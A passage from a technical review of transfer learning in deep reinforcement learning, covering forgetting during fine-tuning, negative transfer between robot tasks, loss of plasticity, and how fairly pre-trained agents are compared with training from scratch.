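The second term is the same as the log barrier when *q* = ½. It helps a weak student because it does not require the student to find the reward. But at λ = 1 the two terms cancel at *p* = √*q*, so with a teacher that succeeds 5% of the time, the student stops improving at a 22% success rate. The student can outperform its teacher, but it reaches 100% only if λ falls to zero.

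Schmitt and colleagues tried six linearly decaying schedules, with final scores from 50.3 to 60.8, and two of them ended slightly below training from scratch. The evidence for the early speed-up is therefore stronger than the evidence that a single teacher improves the final score.

The same penalty is now widely used. Baker and colleagues used it to preserve their Minecraft agent's pre-trained skills. Proximal Policy Distillation adds it to PPO, and *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes that method as closely related work.

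### Why kickstarting fails on unfamiliar states

Kickstarting relies on the teacher behaving sensibly in every state the student visits. In the state coverage gap, the student spends early training in states the teacher has never seen, where the teacher's action probabilities are essentially arbitrary. If the teacher gives the necessary action a probability of 0.1%, a student with λ = 1 stalls at about 3%. In AppleRetrieval with *c* = 0.1, the teacher goes left on the way out, so the penalty pulls the student away from the apple.

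Reducing λ over time would not solve this. The agent could eventually learn to handle the early states, but until then the penalty would apply only to those states and would not preserve the skills needed later. Cloning on stored states avoids both problems because it constrains the agent only where the teacher was competent, even while the agent is visiting other states.

### Results on NetHack, Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

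For NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues started from the strongest neural policy of the time, which had learned by cloning 115 billion steps of play by a rule-based bot called AutoAscend. This policy scored 5,218 points playing as a Human Monk. They trained the critic alone for 500 million steps, then fine-tuned the policy with an asynchronous version of PPO. The table shows results for the final version of each agent, averaged over 1,000 games.

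| Agent | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

In NetHack, plain fine-tuning destroyed a good policy and ended no better than training from scratch. EWC limited the damage but still finished below the starting policy. Kickstarting, which penalizes divergence from the pre-trained policy, doubled the starting score with a penalty weight that began at 0.5 and slowly decayed. It suits NetHack because the pre-trained policy had also been trained on the early states, so its actions there were worth imitating.

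The researchers also switched off the entropy bonus for agents with a retention method, which may account for part of the gap between those agents and plain fine-tuning. The cloning agent also trained on recorded games by AutoAscend, so it received more expert examples during fine-tuning as well as protection from forgetting.

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores rooms full of traps and rarely earns a reward. Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game, starting in Room 1. They used PPO with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Cloning on stored states led to faster learning and a higher final score than either plain fine-tuning or training from scratch. The agents with and without cloning began to diverge after about 20 million steps, when they started to reach Room 7. EWC learned faster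 than plain fine-tuning but levelled off at a lower score.

The robot experiment used SAC to train a simulated arm to complete four Meta-World tasks in a row within one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg, and push an object around a wall. Pre-training had taught the agent to do the last two with 100% success. Across at least 20 runs, plain fine-tuning did almost the same as training from scratch. Cloning worked best, followed by episodic memory and then EWC. The agent with cloning completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts, or about 95% per task if all four were equally hard.

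### Evidence that forgetting is the cause

A retention loss could help for reasons other than preserving skills, for example by making training more stable. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore tested the skills themselves during fine-tuning.

On the robot, success on the two known stages fell to zero soon after fine-tuning began. After 100,000 steps, the network still gave high probability to some of the correct actions for pushing an object around the wall, but it no longer completed the task. After 500,000 steps, the correct actions had become improbable throughout the task. The agent later relearned the task, but the old actions never regained their original probability, so it had apparently found a different solution. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, plain fine-tuning likewise reduced success in Room 7 until the agent returned there, while cloning and EWC kept success close to the pre-trained level.

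The order of the tasks gives the clearest evidence. When the known stages came first, the agent forgot nothing, and plain fine-tuning matched or slightly beat the retention methods. The researchers then put between one and four new stages before the known ones. The table gives forward transfer for pushing an object around a wall. A value of 0 means no gain over training from scratch.

| New stages before the known ones | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning on stored states |
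|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

A single unfamiliar stage removed most of the benefit of pre-training, and four removed all of it. Cloning's scores are far higher than those from the earlier Meta-World sequences, where no design did much better than training from scratch. However, each task in those sequences was new to the agent, while here the agent only had to keep a skill it already had.

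Forgetting can occur even when the early and late states do not look very different. The researchers created new stages by copying the known ones and shifting every observation by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused complete forgetting. Wider or deeper networks did not reliably help. Cloning worked at every network size they tried. It also worked with only 100 stored states, though the agent then lost more of its skill at first. EWC tended to fail with two-layer networks, possibly because the penalty left such a small network too little freedom to learn.

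Experiments in NetHack show the limits of each method. The researchers saved 200 games at the point where the AutoAscend bot first reached Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle level, and had each agent continue from there. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate points but gives access to valuable equipment. Plain fine-tuning lost the skill. Kickstarting also preserved it poorly, because the agent never reached Sokoban in early training and so the penalty never covered it. Cloning preserved it by training on the bot's games. But in full games almost no agent got far enough to use the skill, and the kickstarted agent still had by far the best overall score.

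Keeping old data may not be necessary when the pre-trained policy already visits the right states. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) discards the pre-training data and fills the new replay buffer with a few runs of the pre-trained policy before fine-tuning starts. This should protect the agent from a bad start to fine-tuning, but it seems unlikely to help with a state coverage gap, since runs that never get past the early states contain no data from later ones.

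### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025; ICLR 2026) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy given answers. The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter language model new tasks in maths, science and tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can.

For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm without a critic. It samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. They added no penalty for drifting from the original model. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks or, for the robot, on opening and closing drawers. Because learning and forgetting both depend on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities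 hardly changed as the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change in behaviour. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time and gives the correct answers B and C 30% and 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any correct answer raises B and C in proportion, towards 75% and 25%, a divergence from the original policy of ln 2.5, or 0.92. Supervised training on answer C alone pushes the model towards 100% C, which is also always correct but has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3. The researchers proved, for a simplified class of policies and a reward of 0 or 1, that the policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

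In a small image classifier, forgetting closely tracked the divergence between the old and new models on the new task. All the training methods fell on one curve, with an R² of 0.96. In the language models the R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well in the classifier (R² of 0.34 to 0.58), which counts against the idea behind EWC. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were constructed to be always correct and as close as possible to the original model's answers.

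A further experiment traced the forgetting to the source of the training answers. Models forgot little under two algorithms that trained them on their own answers, whether or not they also learned from their mistakes, and forgot more under two that used fixed answers. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently came to the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. When they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, supervised fine-tuning gained 25.5 percentage points on the puzzles and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. GRPO gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing GRPO's penalty for drift made little difference in most cases.

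The link between forgetting and divergence is less certain. It did not always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case where reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than supervised training despite a larger divergence.

### Why the two findings are compatible

RL's Razor compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, but a method can cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning and still cause enough to ruin a NetHack agent. The two studies also measure different kinds of skill loss. The language-model experiments use a fixed set of training questions, so the model can practise any of them from the first step, even if it answers the others badly. A NetHack player has to survive the first level before it can practise the second. Learning from its own actions keeps the policy close to its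 old behaviour in the states it visits, but does not protect that behaviour in the states it does not visit.

With a state coverage gap, the pre-trained policy is wrong in the early states, so its behaviour must change a lot. If forgetting grows with divergence, it should be severe in this case. RL's Razor also did not cover off-policy algorithms that collect their own data, such as SAC, which the robot-arm experiment used. The use of off-policy algorithms cannot be the whole explanation, since the agents in NetHack and *Montezuma's Revenge* used versions of PPO, which is on-policy.

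*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the NetHack problem in language models, even with a fixed set of questions. In GRPO, a question contributes to learning only if the sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, because otherwise every advantage is zero. The model's current ability therefore determines which questions it learns from. If it forgets how to solve a question so thoroughly that all its sampled answers are wrong, it gets no signal to relearn it from.

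To test whether this shifting mixture causes forgetting, they saved the successful answers from a GRPO run and used them for supervised training, either in the order the run had produced them or shuffled. They then measured how far each model ended below its own best performance on each question. For a Llama model learning to program, the shortfall was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The answers and training settings were identical, so the difference must come from the order.

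The proposed remedy is close to cloning on stored states. It saves successful answers and keeps training the model on them during reinforcement learning, choosing more often the questions that the model now tends to get wrong. This reduced forgetting in seven of eight tests. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 58.6%, because plain GRPO had stopped learning within 150 steps. The gain was much smaller on other tasks, and only 0.2 points for one model learning maths. A penalty for drifting from the original model was less reliable. It protects only what the original model could already do and also discourages the model from abandoning its old mistakes.

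Average scores can also hide forgetting. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models that process images and text on one subject at a time. Average scores on other benchmarks stayed flat, but the score on the worst-affected benchmark fell by up to 67%. With every existing defence they tried, the score on some benchmark fell by at least 36%. Their own method, which constrains the model on sequences of random tokens, kept the worst loss between 0.1% and 9.1%. The stored inputs did not need to resemble the skills they protected, which is surprising given the results with stored game states. It is unclear whether random inputs would work for a small game-playing network.

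### When retention costs more than it saves

Retention methods can also slow learning, and large pre-trained models may not need them. In *Simple Recipe Works*, robot models learned a series of tasks with GRPO and low-rank updates. On one set of tasks, plain fine-tuning finished with an average success rate of 81.2% and lost only 0.3 points on earlier tasks. EWC lost 0.7 points and finished at 66.1%, so its penalty seems mainly to have held back learning. Forgetting increased when the researchers removed the large pre-trained model, the low-rank updates or the on-policy algorithm.

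Off-policy learning appears to need more protection against forgetting. *ACCRUE* (2026) compares its own off-policy method with ordinary experience replay, starting both from the same pre-trained robot model and training them on a sequence of tasks. The final forgetting score was 0.53 with ordinary replay and 0.04 with the new method.

A retention loss also preserves the pre-trained policy's faults, so its strength is hard to choose when the policy is good in some respects and poor in others. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) addresses a humanoid robot's natural gait deteriorating during fine-tuning by adjusting the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning as training proceeds. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that retention can stop the agent from improving on a poor pre-trained policy.

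## When pre-training gives no gain or does harm

Retention methods preserve old skills, which helps only if the target task requires those skills. On some tasks, agents that kept nearly all of their old skills still learned far worse than agents that started from random weights.

### Robot tasks that an agent can no longer learn

The clearest cases come from Meta-World's simulated robot arm. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained SAC and PPO agents for 3 million steps on each of three tasks in a row: sweeping an object into a hole (sweep-into), pushing an object around a wall (push-wall) and closing a window (window-close). They fine-tuned all the agents' weights, with no penalty for forgetting. From scratch, both algorithms learn push-wall well within 3 million steps, and SAC succeeds about 80% of the time. After sweep-into, neither learned push-wall at all. Both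 then did much better on window-close.

To find out how common such failures are, Ahn and colleagues picked 24 tasks that an agent can learn from scratch, sorted them into eight groups by name (such as Push, Door and Window), and ran 780 experiments in which an agent learned one task and then another. The harm depended on which tasks were paired and in what order. With SAC, plate-sliding tasks rarely caused harm or were harmed. Pushing tasks caused little harm when learned first but were harmed when learned second, and sweeping tasks did badly in both positions. Harm was generally greater with PPO than with SAC, both on these tasks and on 24 pairs from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks such as balancing a pole.

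The researchers then built sequences of eight tasks. The Hard sequence included six pairs where pre-training had done harm, such as opening a tap and then pushing an object. The Easy sequence used only pairs where it had not, and the Random sequence shuffled eight tasks. The table gives the average difference in success rate, in percentage points, compared with training from scratch.

| Method | Easy, SAC | Easy, PPO | Hard, SAC | Hard, PPO | Random, SAC | Random, PPO |
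|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −9.6 | −37.9 | −50.0 | −62.4 | −19.3 | −42.5 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | −7.1 | −53.6 | −45.7 | −67.6 | −26.0 | −37.5 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning on stored states | −5.7 | −42.5 | −51.3 | −60.8 | −27.6 | −43.8 |
| Reset and distil | −0.2 | +2.5 | −4.1 | +2.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 |

These averages include the first task of each sequence, which earlier training cannot harm. Over the other seven tasks of the Hard sequence, PPO therefore lost about 71 points. It also lost 38 points on the Easy sequence, so its results on pairs of tasks did not predict its results on a longer series.

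Forgetting cannot explain these losses. The agents that used behavioural cloning on stored states lost less than 5 points on their old tasks, yet learned new ones about as badly as agents with no protection against forgetting. In the experiments of Wołczyk and colleagues, cloning helped because the target task contained stages the agents had already mastered. Here each target was a different task, and the old behaviour was of little use.

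### Why resetting and distilling avoids the harm

Ahn and colleagues' remedy, Reset and Distill, separates learning a task from remembering it. It uses two policy networks and repeats four steps for each task.

1. Give the online actor and critic new random weights.
2. Train them on the task with SAC or PPO as usual.
3. Run the trained actor to collect about a million states, with its action probabilities in each.
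4. Train a second network, the offline actor, to copy those probabilities. Mix in 10,000 stored examples from each earlier task so that it does not forget them.

The online learner has no earlier training that could harm it. The offline actor starts the new task with its old weights, but it learns by supervised copying, so it does not need to discover the task through exploration, and a poor starting policy does not spoil its training data.

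An ablation shows that access to an old network's features can be enough to hinder learning. An earlier method, Progress & Compress, also trains one network on each new task and then compresses the result into another, but it feeds the old network's features to the learner, much as a progressive network does. With that connection, SAC struggled on push-wall after sweep-into even when its own weights had been reset. Only an agent with both new weights and no connection learned the task. Lateral connections did less harm in the Meta-World tests of progressive networks, where they performed only slightly worse than training from scratch.

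Reset and Distill gives up positive transfer, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge. Every task takes the full 3 million steps, plus the extra play for copying, so for someone who cares only about the target task, the method amounts to training from scratch. Its design guarantees the near-zero scores in the table, which make it a useful baseline for any method claimed to transfer. The published version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer do not solve the problem of negative transfer either.

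### Small visual changes in Breakout

Pre-training can fail even when the target task looks much like the original. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained A3C on the Atari game Breakout and then altered only the background. One version had a rectangle the size of a brick, another had a square that moved between three positions, and the others had green lines or diagonal stripes. The trained agent scored about 300 points on the original game but at most 3 on any of the new versions.

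Fine-tuning for 60 million frames did not help. The researchers tried several combinations of frozen, copied and newly initialised layers. At best, the pre-trained agents took as long to learn as agents trained from scratch. With the rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while the pre-trained ones struggled to pass 200 and varied widely between runs.

Gamrian and Goldberg showed that the trained policy could still play Breakout. They trained a separate image generator to turn each altered frame into an ordinary Breakout frame, using 100,000 frames of the new version that an untrained agent had collected. With no further training, the old policy then scored between 300 and 362 on all four versions. The failure therefore came from how the network processed the image, and fine-tuning fixed this no faster than a new network learned to process images from scratch.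 A plausible reason, as in the two-action example, is that the agents gave high probability to the wrong actions. Gamrian and Goldberg noticed that their agents had learned to score with as few movements as possible.

The Breakout paper describes its results as consistent with the 2016 experiments on variants of Pong. Retraining only the output layer failed in both, but fine-tuning the whole network had a mean transfer score of 181% on Pong. The Pong figure averages the best 3 of 25 runs with different settings, while the Breakout curves average three runs that differ only in their random seed. Some of the Breakout agents might have succeeded with better settings.

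In the racing game Road Fighter, where the levels differ in background and road width, an agent trained with A2C (the synchronous version of A3C) scored more than 10,000 points on level 1 and 0 on each of the other three. Translating the images raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The researchers then recorded the agent playing five games on each level with translated images, trained a new network with random weights to copy that play, and continued with A2C.

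| Level | Frames to reach 10,000 points, from scratch | Frames after copying the translated policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 159 million | 38.6 million |
| 3 | 54.4 million | 21 million |
| 4 | 111 million | 13.4 million |

Learning was 2.6 to 8 times as fast, not counting the 100 million frames on level 1. As in Reset and Distill, the new network received the old agent's behaviour but none of its weights. Here, though, the old behaviour was good enough on the new level to speed up learning.

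### Loss of plasticity

Pre-training may also leave a network worse at learning anything new, whatever the next task is. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, define plasticity as the share of the avoidable loss that a network removes within a fixed budget of *t* updates, averaged over possible tasks:

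$$\rho = 1 - \frac{L(\theta_t)-L^*}{L(\theta_0)-L^*}$$

Here $L(\theta_0)$ is the loss on the new task before training, $L(\theta_t)$ is the loss after *t* updates, and $L^*$ is the lowest loss the network could reach. If the loss starts at 2.1, falls to 0.6, and the lowest it could reach is 0.1, the network has removed 75% of the avoidable loss. Another network that reaches 1.1 in the same number of updates has removed 50%, so it is less plastic.

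In reinforcement learning the best possible result is usually unknown, so experimenters compare a network that keeps its weights with one trained from scratch. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with PPO. Their agent walked through small mazes, collecting blue jewels and avoiding red ones. After each round of training on 100 mazes, they changed the task. In one condition they scrambled the image's pixels, and in another they replaced the mazes with 100 new ones drawn at random in the same way.

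The agent that kept its weights did worse from round to round in both conditions, and worse than an agent reset before each round. In the new-maze condition, the rules, appearance and distribution of mazes stayed the same. What the agent had learned still applied, so its decline came from a reduced ability to learn (loss of plasticity) rather than a mismatch between tasks.

Juliani and Ash found that the decline coincided with larger weights and more dead units, which output zero for every input. Penalties that keep the weights small or close to their initial values reduced the problem in every condition. Replacing the output layer did not fix it in any condition. This matters for transfer because researchers routinely replace only the output layer before fine-tuning.

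Rosseau and colleagues offer an explanation of what goes wrong in the weights. To a first approximation, one gradient step changes the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g^\top K g$$

where η is the learning rate, *g* is the change in outputs that the task calls for, and *K* is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in each direction. Suppose *K* is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The learning rate must stay below about 1/100 to keep the strong direction stable, and progress in the weak direction is then a hundredth of what it could be. A new network with well-chosen initial weights is roughly even in all directions. Long training makes it uneven, and a new task may need exactly the directions that have become weak.

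AdamO, an optimiser designed to preserve a network's ability to learn, adds a small separate step that pushes each weight matrix *W* back towards orthogonality by reducing $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$. In a test with PPO, the agent played four miniature Atari games in 20 cycles, for a total of 1.2 billion steps, with the input channels shuffled at every switch. Ordinary PPO gradually lost its ability to learn the games, while PPO with AdamO kept its performance through all 20 cycles. The benchmark is deliberately harsh, with 80 switches between tasks, whereas most transfer experiments involve one.

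### Collapsed exploration in PPO

In tasks with continuous actions, reduced exploration may explain part of an apparent loss of plasticity. The standard deviation σ of PPO's actions tends to shrink as the agent becomes competent. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that, under mild conditions, as σ shrinks, the size of PPO's gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of its objective at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature rises about a hundredfold, and a learning rate that was safe at first becomes far too large.

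They tested this on a standard benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps. Ordinary PPO collapsed after about 4 million steps. The published remedies that prevent collapse also kept σ higher, although they were designed to act on the weights. One of these remedies is a penalty on large weights. When Grieco and colleagues copied the σ values from a run with this penalty into ordinary PPO, it did about as well as PPO with the penalty. Cutting the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse, but the robot earned only about half as much reward as with the better methods. Stable training was therefore not enough, and the agent also needed enough noise to find new behaviour.

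In their last experiment, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated seven-joint arm to reach targets, locked its first joint, and continued training. Agents whose σ was reset to its initial value of 1 solved the changed task within about 10 million steps. Agents that kept their small σ did much worse, even with an entropy bonus. The difference remained when the researchers ran one policy from each group on a real arm with 50 targets. Both groups kept all their other weights, so resetting this one number caused the difference. The researchers did not train an agent from scratch with the joint locked, so the result shows how to improve fine-tuning but not whether it beats starting again.

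Off-policy agents, which learn from stored experience, may lose plasticity in another way. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), a theoretical study, attributes the loss to gradients that shrink during training and to a neural tangent kernel that loses rank, meaning that the network can no longer change its outputs in some directions. In Grieco and colleagues' analysis of PPO, by contrast, the gradients grow. The term "plasticity loss" therefore covers at least two different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

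### Mismatch or lost plasticity?

A network that has lost plasticity should learn any new task badly, and longer pre-training should make this worse. If the problem is instead a mismatch between the pre-training and target tasks, the harm depends on the pair, and the same weights may work well for another target.

The Meta-World failures look more like mismatch. Ahn and colleagues measured four published signs of lost plasticity during the three-task sequence and got conflicting results. The networks had many inactive units and a low feature rank, which suggest lost plasticity, but the curvature and how far the weights had moved suggested the opposite. Four remedies, each aimed at one of these signs, left success on push-wall far below that of training from scratch. Collapsed noise cannot explain the PPO failures either, because the settings kept σ at 0.5 or above.

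Their other argument is that agents that had failed on push-wall went on to learn window-close, which a network unable to learn should not do. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since window-close may be easy enough for a damaged network to learn. The stronger evidence is that, over 780 runs, the effect depended on which tasks were paired and in what order.

A fine-tuned agent can learn poorly both because the target task differs from the source task and because its network has lost some of its ability to learn. Comparing it with an agent trained from scratch cannot separate these causes. Researchers could separate them by also fine-tuning the agent on a fresh sample of its source task, like the new mazes of Juliani and Ash. If it learns that badly too, the problem is in the network.

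### Does the algorithm family matter?

Pre-training harmed PPO more than SAC in the Meta-World tests, and some evidence suggests that PPO also gains less from it than value-based methods do. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers, and continued training on another game. The table gives average returns over the last 200 episodes, across three random seeds.

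| Source → target | DQN from scratch | DQN pre-trained | PPO from scratch | PPO pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

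DQN gained on five of the six pairs, though one gain was negligible. QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, gained on four, and PPO gained on one.

Halvagal and colleagues link the difference to how the networks group states. In a grid of four squares with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images. Each is one step from the goal, so they have the same value, but the best action is right from the first and up from the second. In a larger maze, DQN gave such mirrored states similar internal features, while PPO gave similar features to states with the same best action, however different their positions. A value-based algorithm that, like PPO, learns from its current policy's experience grouped states as DQN did. This suggests that the grouping comes from what the network learns to predict, not from how the agent collects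 data.

If that is right, DQN's features represent the structure of the game, which another game may partly share, while PPO's features represent which button to press, which is of little use when the buttons do something else. This is the opposite of the earlier expectation that values would be harder to transfer than policies.

The Atari evidence for this explanation is weak. Eight of the 12 differences in the table are smaller than the standard deviation of one of the scores being compared, and the largest change is a drop in DQN's performance when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that this pair failed because the mirror symmetry runs left to right in Space Invaders and top to bottom in Pong. But Breakout has the same symmetry as Space Invaders, and DQN gained a little when it moved from Breakout to Pong. The researchers also did not test whether the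 explanation is causal, though they propose doing so by training PPO with an extra loss that makes it group mirrored states and checking whether it transfers better. When they pre-trained for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, the gains largely disappeared for the value-based agents too. They suspect this was due to lost plasticity.

A larger study of a value-based agent gave better results, but on easier transfers. In 2022, Rusu and colleagues trained a version of Rainbow for 200 million steps on the basic versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway, then fine-tuned it for 10 million steps on the games' other built-in variants. There were 72 variants, including the three basic versions, with changes such as invisible aliens, a narrower paddle or denser traffic. In most cases, the fine-tuned agent beat both an agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps and the pre-trained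 agent without further training.

The gains from pre-training were uneven. On many Freeway variants there was less to gain, because an agent trained from scratch also learned a good deal in 10 million steps. On some versions of Breakout, the pre-trained agent, with no further training, outscored an agent trained on that version for 200 million steps. The researchers chose settings separately for each variant and reported the best three agents, which tends to raise the scores. They did not test a policy-gradient agent, so the study cannot show that value-based methods transfer better.

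Tests by Malagón and colleagues on Space Invaders and Freeway showed that PPO also transfers well between variants of one game. On the Sonic levels, joint pre-training doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%, the opposite of the ranking that Halvagal and colleagues found.

The reversal seems more likely to come from the choice of source tasks than from PPO having more room to improve on Sonic. The Sonic agents pre-trained on 47 levels of closely related games, and the Atari agents on a single game unlike the target. A PPO agent trained on one game can do well with features tied to that game's controls, while training on 47 levels with the same controls favors features that work on all of them. Room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also started far behind DQN on Pong, and there pre-training made it worse. No one has tested the effect of source tasks directly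 by pre-training both PPO and DQN on one game and on many.

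## How fair the comparisons with training from scratch are

Most published gains from transfer are measured by comparing two agents trained for the same number of steps on the target task, one starting with pre-trained weights and the other with random ones. This comparison doesn't count the steps used for pre-training. The agent trained from scratch may also be a weak baseline, and researchers often report only a few chosen runs.

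### The cost of pre-training

Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, distinguish two ways to treat the time spent on source tasks. Weak transfer ignores it, so the pre-trained agent's learning curve starts at time zero. Strong transfer includes it, so the curve is shifted later by the length of pre-training. Most results for policy-gradient agents are for weak transfer.

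In the Sonic experiment, the 50 million useful steps of joint training were used for 11 test levels, so counting pre-training adds about 4.5 million steps to the one million on each level. A matching PPO baseline would train from scratch for about 5.5 million steps per level, but Nichol and colleagues stopped theirs at one million.

Even 4.5 million pre-training steps per level is a low estimate. The joint run needed hundreds of millions of steps to converge, and counting 300 million would raise the estimate to 27 million per level. The researchers learned that 50 million was enough only by fine-tuning saved copies of the policy on the test levels, which took 11 million steps per copy.

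If *S* steps of pre-training serve *N* target tasks with *T* steps each, the cost per task is *T* + *S*/*N*.

| Target tasks sharing 50 million steps | Pre-training per task | Total per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 51 million |
| 11 | 4.5 million | 5.5 million |
| 50 | 1 million | 2 million |
| 500 | 0.1 million | 1.1 million |

If PPO needed 3 million steps from scratch to match what fine-tuning achieves in 1 million, pre-training would save 2 million steps per level. After 25 levels, it would have saved as many steps as it took.

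In *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) designed their pre-training to be shared across tasks. For each robot body, they collected 7 million samples of task-independent exploratory movement and trained a network to predict which action produces a given change of position. They then loaded its weights into PPO's actor and critic. On one four-legged robot, they used the same samples for seven tasks, including climbing and jumping, which works out to 1 million samples per task. The other two robots had one task each, so all 7 million samples count toward that task. Sample efficiency improved by 36.2% on average across the nine tasks.

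Leaving pre-training steps out of the comparison is reasonable when source steps take much less time than target steps. For the Jaco arm, a real step took about 140 times as long as a simulated one, so total training time was only 28 hours even with pre-training included. This argument does not apply to Sonic, where source and target steps run on the same emulator.

Environment steps alone may also be the wrong measure. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) recommends measuring performance against both environment steps and wall-clock time, because the time needed to produce a working policy is often the real limit when training in simulation.

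A fair comparison also has to account for how recorded data were produced. Even counting recordings and test runs, Kernbach and colleagues' full method needed 86.1% fewer steps than PPO from scratch on the tasks where PPO reached the target. They did not count the training of the experts, which is fair if the expert would in practice be a person or an existing controller, but not if someone has to train it first.

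### The choice of baseline

Joint training doubled PPO's score on Sonic, but the best pre-trained agent beat Rainbow trained from scratch by only 14%. The first figure measures the effect of pre-training on PPO. The second is more useful to someone who wants to learn a new level and can choose any algorithm.

The 14% lead looks weaker in the scores for individual levels. The jointly trained PPO agent beat Rainbow on 6 of the 11 levels and lost on 5. Green Hill accounted for more than half of the lead, which falls to 7% without it. At the end of the million steps, the lead over all 11 levels was 6%, or 220 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with three runs of each agent.

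A baseline can also be weak because nobody tuned it. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* where a new algorithm seems far better than DQN on a lunar-landing task. The DQN agent was using settings chosen for another task, and it did much better after retuning. They note that researchers spend months on their own method and rarely give the baseline the same attention, and they advise testing, at a minimum, the same number of settings for each.

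One setting can matter as much as pre-training does. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must earn reward while obeying safety limits, reports that reducing PPO's clipping range, which restricts how far an update can move action probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO-based methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A badly chosen clipping range in the baseline could therefore create an apparent transfer score of 240% or more.

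Tuning can change rankings too. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 114 sets of recorded data, and careful tuning often reordered the algorithms. Behavioural cloning, which often ranks near the bottom in published comparisons, became much more competitive. This is indirect evidence about fine-tuning because the agents learned only from recordings, but there is little reason to expect online training to be less sensitive to tuning.

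A comparison can still be unfair when both agents use the same settings, as in Nichol and colleagues' work, because a pre-trained policy may do well with a few large batches of experience while a random policy may need many small updates to get started. Each agent needs its own search for settings, with the same budget.

### Reporting the best runs

The progressive network experiments averaged the best 3 of 25 runs, each with a random seed and randomly chosen settings. If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution, the best 3 of 25 average about 1.58 standard deviations above its true mean, so this method favors agents with more variable scores as well as those with higher means. The table compares invented pre-trained agents with an agent trained from scratch.

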